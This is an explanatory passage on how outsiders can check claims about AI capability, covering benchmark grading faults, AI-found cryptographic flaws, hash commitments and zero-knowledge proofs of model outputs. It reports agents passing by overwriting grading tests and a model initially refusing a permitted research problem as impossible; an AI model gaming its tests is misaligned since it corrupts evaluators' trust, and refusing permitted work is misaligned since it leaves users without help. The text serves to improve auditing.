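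A provider that picks its own graders can pick lenient ones. A single point would have mattered here, because 35 was the lowest score that earned gold, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). But both companies put their proofs online, so any competent mathematician can grade them again. This is a substantial safeguard for OpenAI's result and makes the lack of an official grade less serious.

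Outsiders cannot repeat the other part of the test, in which each company ran its own model. According to DeepMind's announcement, the IMO's review did not cover its "system, processes, or underlying model". The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate how much computing the companies had used, whether humans had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an opinion article by the mathematician Emily Riehl, quotes Dolinar and adds that AI models often write several solutions and submit the best, an option students don't have.

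Our information about the conditions comes from the companies. OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. DeepMind said its model kept to the same time limit. The company also disclosed that it had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO questions. The official grade therefore confirms that DeepMind's proofs were correct, but not that a particular model could produce them again under the same conditions.

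At the 2026 IMO, companies received the problems only after the students took the exam, had to submit within a time limit, and left the grading to the organisers, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, both announced full marks. Late release and a deadline leave less room to tune a model to the problems. The rules also banned human intervention, but organisers who receive only the finished proofs can do little to enforce this.

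Independent experts can disagree too. First Proof's referees sorted answers into four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejected, and an answer that needed only minor revisions counted as correct. Some answers in the second batch were borderline by that standard. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system scored six out of ten, while Scientific American reported six or seven. On a ten-problem test, one borderline answer changes the score by ten percentage points.

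### When the grader or the task is faulty

Most agent benchmarks use a program as the grader, and it can make the same mistake thousands of times. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks for faults in their tasks and grading. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being measured, or couldn't pass despite having it. Seven had graders that misjudged whether the agent had done the job.

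The table gives the largest errors the team measured, along with those in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark the team helped correct. The figures are for the benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Some requests are impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (software work) | Agents could overwrite the tests that graded them | 100% possible with no task solved |
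| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The grader tried too narrow a range of inputs | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (finding security flaws) | The grader counted some failed attacks as successes | About 33 points too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The OSWorld error made scores too low instead, so a faulty test can also make a provider's honest claim look false.

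The most relevant case for the bug-fixing agent is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs from Python projects, which grades a fix by running tests. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents' wrong fixes had passed the tests on 5.2% of its tasks. As a result, 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard were incorrect.

Drawing more tasks doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose an agent really fixes 86% of bugs, and the tests wrongly accept 30% of its bad fixes. It will score about 90% (86 + 0.3 × 14) whether the auditor draws 500 bugs or 10,000. Commit-sample-prove doesn't help either, because it would produce a valid proof of the inflated score.

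Auditors can catch many of these faults with little effort before the real test. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and a reference solution should pass every one. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, the hard tasks may have a shortcut. The team found one of CVE-Bench's faults because agents kept passing one type of attack in trial runs. Closing that shortcut lowered agents' success rates by 10%. Where an AI model does the grading, the auditor should first compare its grades with those of human graders on a sample.

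In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed faulty FrontierMath problems that experts had written, so errors on this scale are not limited to tests with simple graders or to 2025.

### The record a test should leave

An outsider who wants to recheck a score needs to see the order of events as well as the result. The record should contain at least these items:

| Item | What an outsider can check with it |
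|---|---|
| The commitment, with a public timestamp | The provider fixed the agent before the draw |
| The task population and the method and date of the draw | The auditor did not pick easy or hard tasks |
| The tasks and reference answers, or a commitment to them | Nobody changed them after seeing the outputs |
| Every output and log, including failed and abandoned runs | The score leaves nothing out |
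| Settings, time, cost and any human help for each task | The run stayed within the limits in the claim |
| The grading program, or each grader's marks and reasons | The grades follow from the outputs |
| Scores for a do-nothing agent and for the reference solutions | The grader can tell failure from success |
| Who ran, graded and paid for the test | Whether anyone had a conflict of interest |
| All earlier audits of the same claim | The pass is not the luckiest of many attempts |

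The draw is easiest to check if the auditor picks the tasks with a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery held after the commitment. Anyone can then repeat the selection. The list of earlier audits matters because the theorem covers a single audit. If a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing each audit, a provider who makes a trivial change and commits again after each failure has a better than even chance of a pass within 14 audits.

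Few benchmarks keep such a record. None of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed met all their reporting criteria, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. First Proof comes closer. For its second batch, the organisers released the systems' outputs, settings and reported costs. *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), an announcement from Harvard CMSA, the mathematics centre that hosted the grading, said that the referees' reports and the reasons for the editors' decisions would also be released.

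An auditor who wants to keep tasks private can publish a commitment to them and show the tasks to a second auditor. The second auditor can regrade the stored outputs without the provider's help, but needs access to the agent to repeat the test. Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run it again, so they can check only the stored outputs.

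## Showing ability with solved problems, including solutions kept secret

For some tasks, the output is all the evidence an outsider needs. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If an agent solves a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check, the provider can publish the solution and needs no examiner to vouch for it. Open problems also offer much of the benefit of fresh tasks, because an agent can't have learned a solution from published work if nobody had published one.

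Cryptography has many such problems. A signature or encryption scheme is secure only while nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem quickly, and someone who claims to have solved it can often show this by breaking the scheme.

### An attack that anyone can run

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let anyone with a public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed a message. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

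HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain hidden symmetry of the lattice, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice, and Mythos found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a private key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security.

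Anthropic released code that carries out the attack, with an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). A sceptic can test it without trusting Anthropic or understanding lattices, by generating a new HAWK-256 key pair, giving the program only the public key, and checking whether it returns the private one. HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to dispute the result, withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com (2026).

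Anthropic published a second result at the same time, which cost about as much to find but is far harder to check. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form scrambles data in seven rounds instead of ten. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run the attack, and a reader has to follow the mathematics to check it. Mythos found the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Anthropic is "much more confident" in a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because a tester can choose a random key and watch the program recover it.

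The HAWK code shows that the weakness is real and that somebody at Anthropic knew of it by July 2026. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the model's part in finding it. The company says the researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. If this is right, the result supports the narrow claim that several copies of this model, working together under light supervision by a non-specialist, can find a serious flaw in a scheme that experts had reviewed. A buyer can't infer from this result how often they would find one.

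### Where the curve seeds came from

The next case is an even clearer example of an easily checked answer, but it is weaker evidence about the agent. ECDSA, a signature standard used across the internet, relies on elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. For many of these curves, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had supplied a 20-byte "seed" that is hashed to give one of the numbers defining the curve. The NSA never explained how it chose the seeds, and some people suspected a backdoor. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

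Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the program, which starts the generator with the current time in seconds, reads off 20 bytes at a time, and rejects each candidate that doesn't give a valid curve. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate version of the program to verify the claim.

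The match cannot be a coincidence. The times fall in 1997 and 1998, which contain about 63 million seconds. Even if someone tried every one of those seconds and the first million candidates from each, the chance of hitting one particular 160-bit seed by luck would be about 1 in 2¹¹⁴. The recipe produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. This leaves the selection rule uncertain, but not the source of the seeds.

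Valsorda's program confirms where the seeds came from, but not who worked it out. Anthropic's headline credits Claude, while Valsorda credits ten named people at Anthropic. One of them, Steve Weis, had earlier written an article on the seeds' origin, so the model's users knew the question well.

The difficulty of the problem is also hard to judge. People had spent years on it, but they were following Solinas's recollection and looking for a phrase. Once someone thinks of a generator started from the clock, a computer can easily try every second in a two-year period. The model may have succeeded because it tried a simple hypothesis that people had neglected. That habit is valuable in research, but this result is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the HAWK attack.

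### Publishing a hash now and the document later

A provider can't always publish a solution immediately. If an agent finds a security hole in widely used software, publishing the details would help criminals before the maintainers could fix it. The provider can instead write the details in a document, publish a hash of it as a commitment, and release the document later to show that it had that exact text when the hash was published.

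Anthropic does this for software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found. On 2 November 2026, the ledger on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard held 7,349 hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each hash covers a file with the name of the software project, the location of the bug, a description, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a separate hash of the code that demonstrates it. The listed contents don't include the random number that usually protects a commitment against guessing, but nobody is likely to guess a long technical description word for word. Anthropic publishes the file once the disclosure period ends, and a reader can then compute its hash with SHA-3-512, a standard hash function, and compare it with the one in the ledger.

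A ledger like this has to keep failed entries. Otherwise a provider could publish a thousand hashes of speculative bug reports, reveal the few reports that turned out to be right, and delete the rest. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and marks failed entries as withdrawn or duplicate. Outsiders can therefore count the withdrawn entries, but they can see only the hash and date of an entry withdrawn before publication.

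The dates are less reliable. The "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that it can be earlier than the date the company computed or first listed the hash. To prove when a commitment was public, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved and dated. Timestamps from an independent service would be a cheap way to prove the date.

The dashboard also gives some figures on how often Claude's reports are right, which a single spectacular bug can't show. In a year, Claude produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. External security firms that work with Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. But the programme gives priority to the most severe findings, so the reviewed sample wasn't random and the rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates. The rate also leaves out the bugs that Claude missed. Anthropic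 considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them.

A hash on its own doesn't show that the hidden document is correct. Until Anthropic opens an entry, an outsider can't tell whether it describes a real vulnerability, a mistake or nonsense.

### Proving knowledge of a secret solution

The simplest way to show that a secret attack works is to use it on a target someone else chose. If Anthropic had wanted to keep the HAWK method secret, an outsider could have sent it 20 new HAWK-256 public keys and waited for the private keys. At the speed of the released code, one server would need about three days. The outsider would learn that HAWK-256 was broken without learning how the attack worked.

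Google's quantum computing group had an attack that it couldn't demonstrate in this way because the computer it needs doesn't exist yet. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer could break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin with at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (a particularly resource-intensive operation), or with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They kept the circuits, the sequences of operations that achieve this, secret in case an attacker used them, and published a zero-knowledge proof for each one instead. People designed these circuits, but the method would work equally well for an agent's discovery.

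The proof for the version with fewer qubits has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | The circuit with a given published hash adds points on the curve correctly for 9,024 test inputs, using at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates and 17 million operations in total |
| Witness | The circuit itself |
| Checking program | A simulator, written in the programming language Rust, that runs the circuit on the test inputs and counts its resources |
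| Proof system | SP1, which proves that a program ran correctly, with a final proof in a compact format called Groth16 |

The checking program hashes the secret circuit, generates the test inputs, simulates the circuit on each one, and stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a resource limit is exceeded. Google restricted the circuits to operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. SP1 divides the record of the program's run into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece and combines the proofs. The combined proof is not zero-knowledge, so SP1 wraps it in a Groth16 proof, which is.

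The program feeds the circuit's data into a function that produces random-looking numbers, which determine the test inputs. This method, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, keeps the order of commit, sample, prove without an auditor to draw the tasks, because any change to the circuit produces a new test.

A prover who works alone can nevertheless make small changes in private until a bad circuit gets an easy test, and this is why the number of inputs is so large. If a circuit gives the wrong answer for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests is at most

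0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

No feasible number of retries would overcome those odds. An auditor who drew the inputs after receiving the commitment and allowed only one attempt could rule out such a circuit with 99% confidence using just 459 inputs. An error rate below 1% is good enough because the full attack would still usually succeed.

The proof covers only point addition, one step of the attack. Babbush and colleagues extend this to the whole attack with a published calculation. The attack needs 28 additions, each with a table lookup that costs 3 × 2¹⁶ gates, for a total of (2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 81 million gates. It also needs 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both figures are within the advertised limits, and any specialist can check the reasoning because it relies on nothing secret.

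A zero-knowledge proof that an agent has solved a problem covers only the check on the solution, not the search that found it, so it takes no more computation for a huge model than for a small one. Proving a test score in zero knowledge takes more work because the proof has to cover the model's own computation.

### A forged proof and a short-lived secret

About two weeks after Google released its proofs, the security company Trail of Bits published one that appeared to beat them. The company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification code accepted the proof, but the circuit actually had about six million Toffoli gates and was worthless as a quantum attack.

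The forgery exploited two mistakes in the checking program. Google had turned off some safety checks on incoming data to reduce the computation needed for the proof. Trail of Bits gave an operation an invalid code number, which made the program carry out the operation but skip the line that counted it. The program also allowed one qubit to be both the input and the output of an operation, which lets a circuit erase information. Real quantum circuits can't do that because every gate has to be reversible.

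The cryptography worked as designed, since the program had run and accepted the circuit, but that acceptance didn't mean what Google intended. Zero gates is an absurd figure, but Trail of Bits could have chosen any upper limit, including a believable two million that a reader might not have questioned. Google has fixed the program, and the forgery doesn't affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the code and clear instructions for using it. A provider that offers a zero-knowledge proof should therefore publish the checking program too, and a verifier should have someone attack the program before relying on the proof.

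The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recounts how André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, combined ideas from the Google group's earlier papers to work out circuits that needed similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. His result, published in the ordinary way, is good independent evidence that Google's estimates were right.

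Craig Gidney, who co-wrote Google's paper, now thinks the team should have published openly. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The announcement also shows criminals and hostile governments whom to coerce. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* also concludes that Google's secrecy backfired. These objections apply most strongly to ideas that others can rediscover. A zero-knowledge proof may still suit a software vulnerability that must stay secret only for the few weeks it takes to fix.

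### A discovery confirmed behind closed doors

Anthropic and OpenAI released much less evidence for a potentially more serious discovery. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In it, the companies name no algorithm and withhold the methods and exact dates of discovery. The statement contains no hash of the findings or zero-knowledge proof.

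Outsiders have to rely on the governments that saw the details. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, and the NSA referred to them in a warning on 2 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the day after the warning that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. The companies linked the discovery to themselves in a statement two days later.

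This is fairly strong evidence that the weaknesses exist. The two agencies have the expertise to judge, and they would look foolish if the discovery turned out to be wrong. They are not fully independent of each other, because the British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The companies are also acting as though they believe it. They now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and moving early is expensive.

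The statement is weak evidence about any particular model because it doesn't name the models, describe the human help they had, or give a cost or a number of attempts. Read literally, it credits the discovery to researchers who were testing models. A relying party can conclude from it that AI now helps experts find important flaws in cryptography, but can't derive from it a capability claim with a success rate and conditions.

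The companies could have published hashes of their technical reports on 5 December without revealing their contents. Readers could then have confirmed later what each company knew on that date. A zero-knowledge proof would have been harder to arrange, because the statement to be proved would normally identify the algorithm, which is one of the things the companies want to hide.

### Hidden attempts

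Even a solution that everyone can check is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds. For one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, and that assumes the provider would have reported a failure. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving each problem, a provider who gives it 69 different problems has an even chance of at least one success to announce. At $100,000 a problem, this would cost $6.9 million, which a large AI company can afford.

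Anthropic's account of the AES attack shows how failures can go unreported. Claude's first runs found nothing, and the model at first refused to work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. Anthropic disclosed this, but a less candid provider could have mentioned only the run that worked. Anthropic also lists smaller improvements to attacks on several other schemes, but does not list any schemes on which Claude made no progress.

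A provider could deal with this by committing to a list of target problems before the agent starts, and later publishing every result. A public benchmark does something similar. Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, which collects many ciphers so that others can measure how well models attack them. Repeated successes also help, if the record includes the failures.

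### Who found the solution?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the prover has a solution, but not whether it came from an agent, an employee or a stolen notebook. Publishing the solution doesn't show where it came from either, as a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations illustrates.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a prize problem asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an answer that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.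 OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model.

The theorem is true whoever is right, but how much it shows about the agents' ability depends heavily on who is. Finding a method for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is a much greater achievement than carrying out a method someone else suggested, even if that also takes great skill. The computer-checked proof doesn't show which of these the agents did. A dated hash of Buckmaster and Alpöge's draft would have shown what the two knew and when, but not whether the idea reached OpenAI. To investigate that, an independent examiner would need the agents' complete logs, the instructions people gave them, and a record of what the model was trained on.

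Anthropic published some material of this type for the AES attack, namely the model's written reasoning from the session that produced the main idea, along with the messages its researcher had sent. In the three days before that idea, the researcher sent three substantive messages, which contained no mathematics but told Claude to stop looking for easy attacks and not to switch to another cipher. Anthropic calls the discovery almost entirely autonomous, which seems fair for the mathematics. But a buyer who left the same model to work alone might have received a report that AES was too hard. Anthropic also chose what to release, so an outsider can't be sure that nothing is missing.

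### Models that prove each answer

For some tasks, a user can check every answer instead of assessing an agent's general ability. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to supply a proof with each output. A fixed verification program, much simpler than the model, accepts or rejects the proof. The paper calls a model self-proving if, for inputs drawn from a given population, it very probably gives a correct answer and convinces the program. The program must also be sound, meaning that any model, however clever or dishonest, has only a small probability of getting it to accept a wrong answer.

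The paper's example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Asked about 1,071 and 462, a model might answer 21 and add the numbers −3 and 7 as its proof. The program makes two checks:

- 21 divides both numbers, since 1,071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22.
- (−3 × 1,071) + (7 × 462) = 21.

The first check shows that 21 is a common divisor. The second shows that any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The user can therefore be sure the answer is right without knowing anything about the model. More generally, the proof may be an exchange in which the program sends questions and the model returns answers.

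Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. It can learn from examples of proofs that the program accepted, or it can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Soundness holds for every input and every model, so a badly trained model produces rejected answers instead of undetected mistakes. An agent whose answers are usually rejected is still no use to a buyer, but the buyer can measure the success rate during normal work.

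The method works only where someone can write a sound verification program. It works best for mathematics that a computer can check, and it also works for software with a precise formal specification. Most bug reports come with neither. The bug-fixing agent's customers have the project's tests, but a wrong fix can pass those, so they still need to know how often the agent's fixes are correct.

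## How a test score is proved in zero knowledge

In commit-sample-prove, the provider finishes the audit by proving a score. The statement it proves is: the model behind this commitment, run on these tasks, gets this score. Liang and colleagues write it as

v = L(f_{A,θ}(S)).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and A for its architecture, meaning the types, sizes and order of its layers. S is the set of tasks, f is the model's output on them, L is the scoring rule or "objective", and v is the score. The verifier knows all of these except θ, for which it has only a commitment. The provider also keeps secret the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its output.

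The proof has to cover the model's arithmetic, which for a large language model means billions of multiplications per token. The verifier must be able to check that arithmetic without redoing it or seeing the weights.

### From 20 images to a published attestation

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) showed how the owner of a secret image-recognition network could prove that a prediction came from it. The paper extended the method to the network's accuracy on a public dataset, and demonstrated it on 20 images with a network of 15 million weights. Even a perfect score on 20 images would support a true accuracy of only about 83% or more, so this was not yet a useful audit. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) allowed several testers to contribute data that they didn't want to publish. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Daniel Kang and colleagues, 2022) extended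 proofs that a verifier can check later, without questioning the provider, to networks large enough to classify ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, turned the idea into a general procedure for publishing test results. (A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no exchange of messages.) It has four steps:

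1. Software converts the model into a circuit, which is a fixed list of additions, multiplications and table lookups. It also produces a large proving key for the provider and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The provider runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and records the outputs.
3. For each test example, the provider makes a proof that a model whose weights have the hash H(W) turns this input into this output.
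4. The provider publishes the proofs, the hash and the verification key together. South and colleagues call the package a verifiable evaluation attestation.

A reader checks each proof, confirms that they all contain the same hash, compares the outputs with the right answers and calculates the accuracy. This exposes every output, which a rival could use to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead combine the proofs into one, but the basic version still reveals the outputs and takes extra computation. A third option is a further proof that reveals only the final score.

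The third option protects the provider best, but it prevents outsiders from studying the results. With the full outputs, someone could discover that a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy does much worse on some groups of people. A relying party should therefore ask for the outputs, and accept a score without them only if the provider has a good reason to hide them.

Customers can also use the package to check later that the same model is answering them. A customer who doubts an answer sends the provider the question and the answer, and demands a proof. The provider makes one with the original proving key. The customer checks it with the published verification key and compares its hash with the one in the attestation. If the provider can't produce a proof with a matching hash, it fails the challenge. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove", because the customer gets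 the answer immediately and the proof afterwards.

Such a proof shows that the tested model can produce the answer, not that it did so at the time. It also covers only the answers that customers challenge. South and colleagues suggest challenging answers at random, so that a provider can't predict which ones it will have to prove.

They tried the procedure on models ranging from linear regression to a language model with 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Later systems handle larger models. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, covered 61 types of layer, enough for most common kinds of network. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a large language model and then prove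 that individual responses came from it. These systems prove single outputs, but a test score is calculated from many.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

Models normally compute in floating point, a format for decimals that rounds after every operation. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the same model can give slightly different results on different software or when it handles more requests at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a proof needs a function with exactly one right output for each input.

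Proof systems therefore use whole numbers in a finite field. For a large prime p, the field contains the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and any result outside that range is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Liang and colleagues multiply each weight by a public scale and round down. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.1234 becomes 123, and −0.5 becomes −500, which is p − 500 in the field. Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales, so 0.5 × 0.25 becomes 500 × 250 = 125,000, which represents 0.125 at a scale of a million. The provider has to bring the result back to the original scale and prove that it rounded correctly.

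A provider could use wrapping to cheat. If p were 101, 60 + 60 would equal 19, and the provider could present 19 as the correct sum. The field that Liang and colleagues use is so large, at about 2²⁵⁵ elements, that no number in a language model could wrap. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime of about 2³¹ because computers handle small numbers faster. A single sum in a large model can reach 2²⁹ or 2³⁰, so Solberg has to prove for every step that nothing has wrapped.

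The provider then commits to the weights. A plain hash would fix them, but Liang and colleagues need a commitment that also lets the provider prove facts about the hidden table. They arrange the weights in a table M and commit to each row i with

C_i = M_i1·g₁ + M_i2·g₂ + … + ρ_i·h,

where g₁, g₂, … and h are public points on an elliptic curve and ρ_i is a random number. To find different weights that give the same C_i, the provider would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers. The random number again prevents anyone from confirming a guess, which would otherwise be easy because rounded weights take few different values.

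### Checking a matrix product with one random vector

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a verifier can check a product much faster than it can compute one. Take these two matrices, written row by row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The provider says that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 5), and multiplies both sides by it:

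- B times r is (40, 54), and A times that is (148, 336).
- C times r is also (148, 336), so the verifier accepts.

If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, C times r would have been (148, 341), and the verifier would have rejected the product.

One random vector is enough because a wrong product passes the check for only a tiny fraction of vectors. If a row of C is wrong, it passes only if the errors in that row, each multiplied by the matching entry of r, add up to zero in the field. Once the verifier has chosen every entry of r except one that multiplies a nonzero error, exactly one value of that last entry makes the sum zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, which is negligible for p near 2²⁵⁵.

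The verifier must choose r after the provider has fixed its answer, just as it must draw the tasks after the provider has fixed the model. If the provider knew in advance that r would be (2, 5), it could change the first row of C from (19, 22) to (24, 20). The first entry of the result would still be 24 × 2 + 20 × 5 = 148, so the verifier would not notice the change.

This check is called Freivalds' algorithm, after Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds, who published it in 1979, according to ARPA Network's blog. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps and the check takes about three million.

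### Sumcheck: the same idea with hidden matrices

That check requires the verifier to see all three matrices, but in an audit the weights are secret. Sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s, reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to claims about single values, which the provider can prove from its commitments.

It starts by extending each table so that the verifier can ask for a value between or beyond its rows and columns. If the rows of A are numbered 0 and 1, then "row u" is (1 − u) times row 0 plus u times row 1, for any number u. Setting u to 0 or 1 gives an original row, and any other u gives a blend of the two. Columns work the same way. Every entry of a table affects almost all of its blends, so two different tables rarely agree at a random point. For tables with 2ⁿ entries, the probability that they agree is at most n/p.

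In the example, suppose the verifier asks about row 2 and column 3 of C. Row 2 is −1 × (19, 22) + 2 × (43, 50) = (67, 78), and column 3 of that is −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100. The usual rule for multiplying matrices also holds for blends, so

C(2, 3) = A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3) = 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

The provider now has to convince the verifier of this sum without showing the matrices:

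1. It sends the polynomial g(X) = A(2, X) × B(X, 3), which works out as (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².
2. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The provider proves from its commitments that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. Their product is 144, so the verifier accepts.

If the provider had claimed 101 instead of 100, it would have needed a different polynomial, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 101. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so checking at a random number reveals the difference with probability at least 1 − 2/p.

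Each round removes one variable. Larger matrices need more rounds, but the number grows slowly. If the two matrices share a dimension of 4,096, the protocol takes 12 rounds, since 2¹² = 4,096. In the full protocol, the provider also masks each polynomial with random numbers, because the polynomials would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but language models also use functions that are awkward to build from them. One of the simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The verifier can write out a table of every permitted input-output pair, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

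With inputs from −2 to 2, the pairs are (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and combines each pair into one number by adding 10 times the output to the input. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22. Suppose the model applied ReLU to 2, −1 and 2 again. Its combined values are 22, −1 and 22, and the provider says that it used the second row once and the last row twice. The verifier picks another random number β and checks that

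1/(β + 22) + 1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) = 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22).

If the provider had falsely claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the combined value would have been 9. The left side would then contain 1/(β + 9), which matches no row of the table, and the two sides would differ for almost every β. In practice the provider proves both sums by sumcheck, so the verifier doesn't see the individual values.

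In a small field, the counts used in this method can also wrap around. Solberg's system needs about 700 billion lookups to prove one text of 16,384 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, but its prime p is only about two billion, so it splits the lookups into batches of fewer than p.

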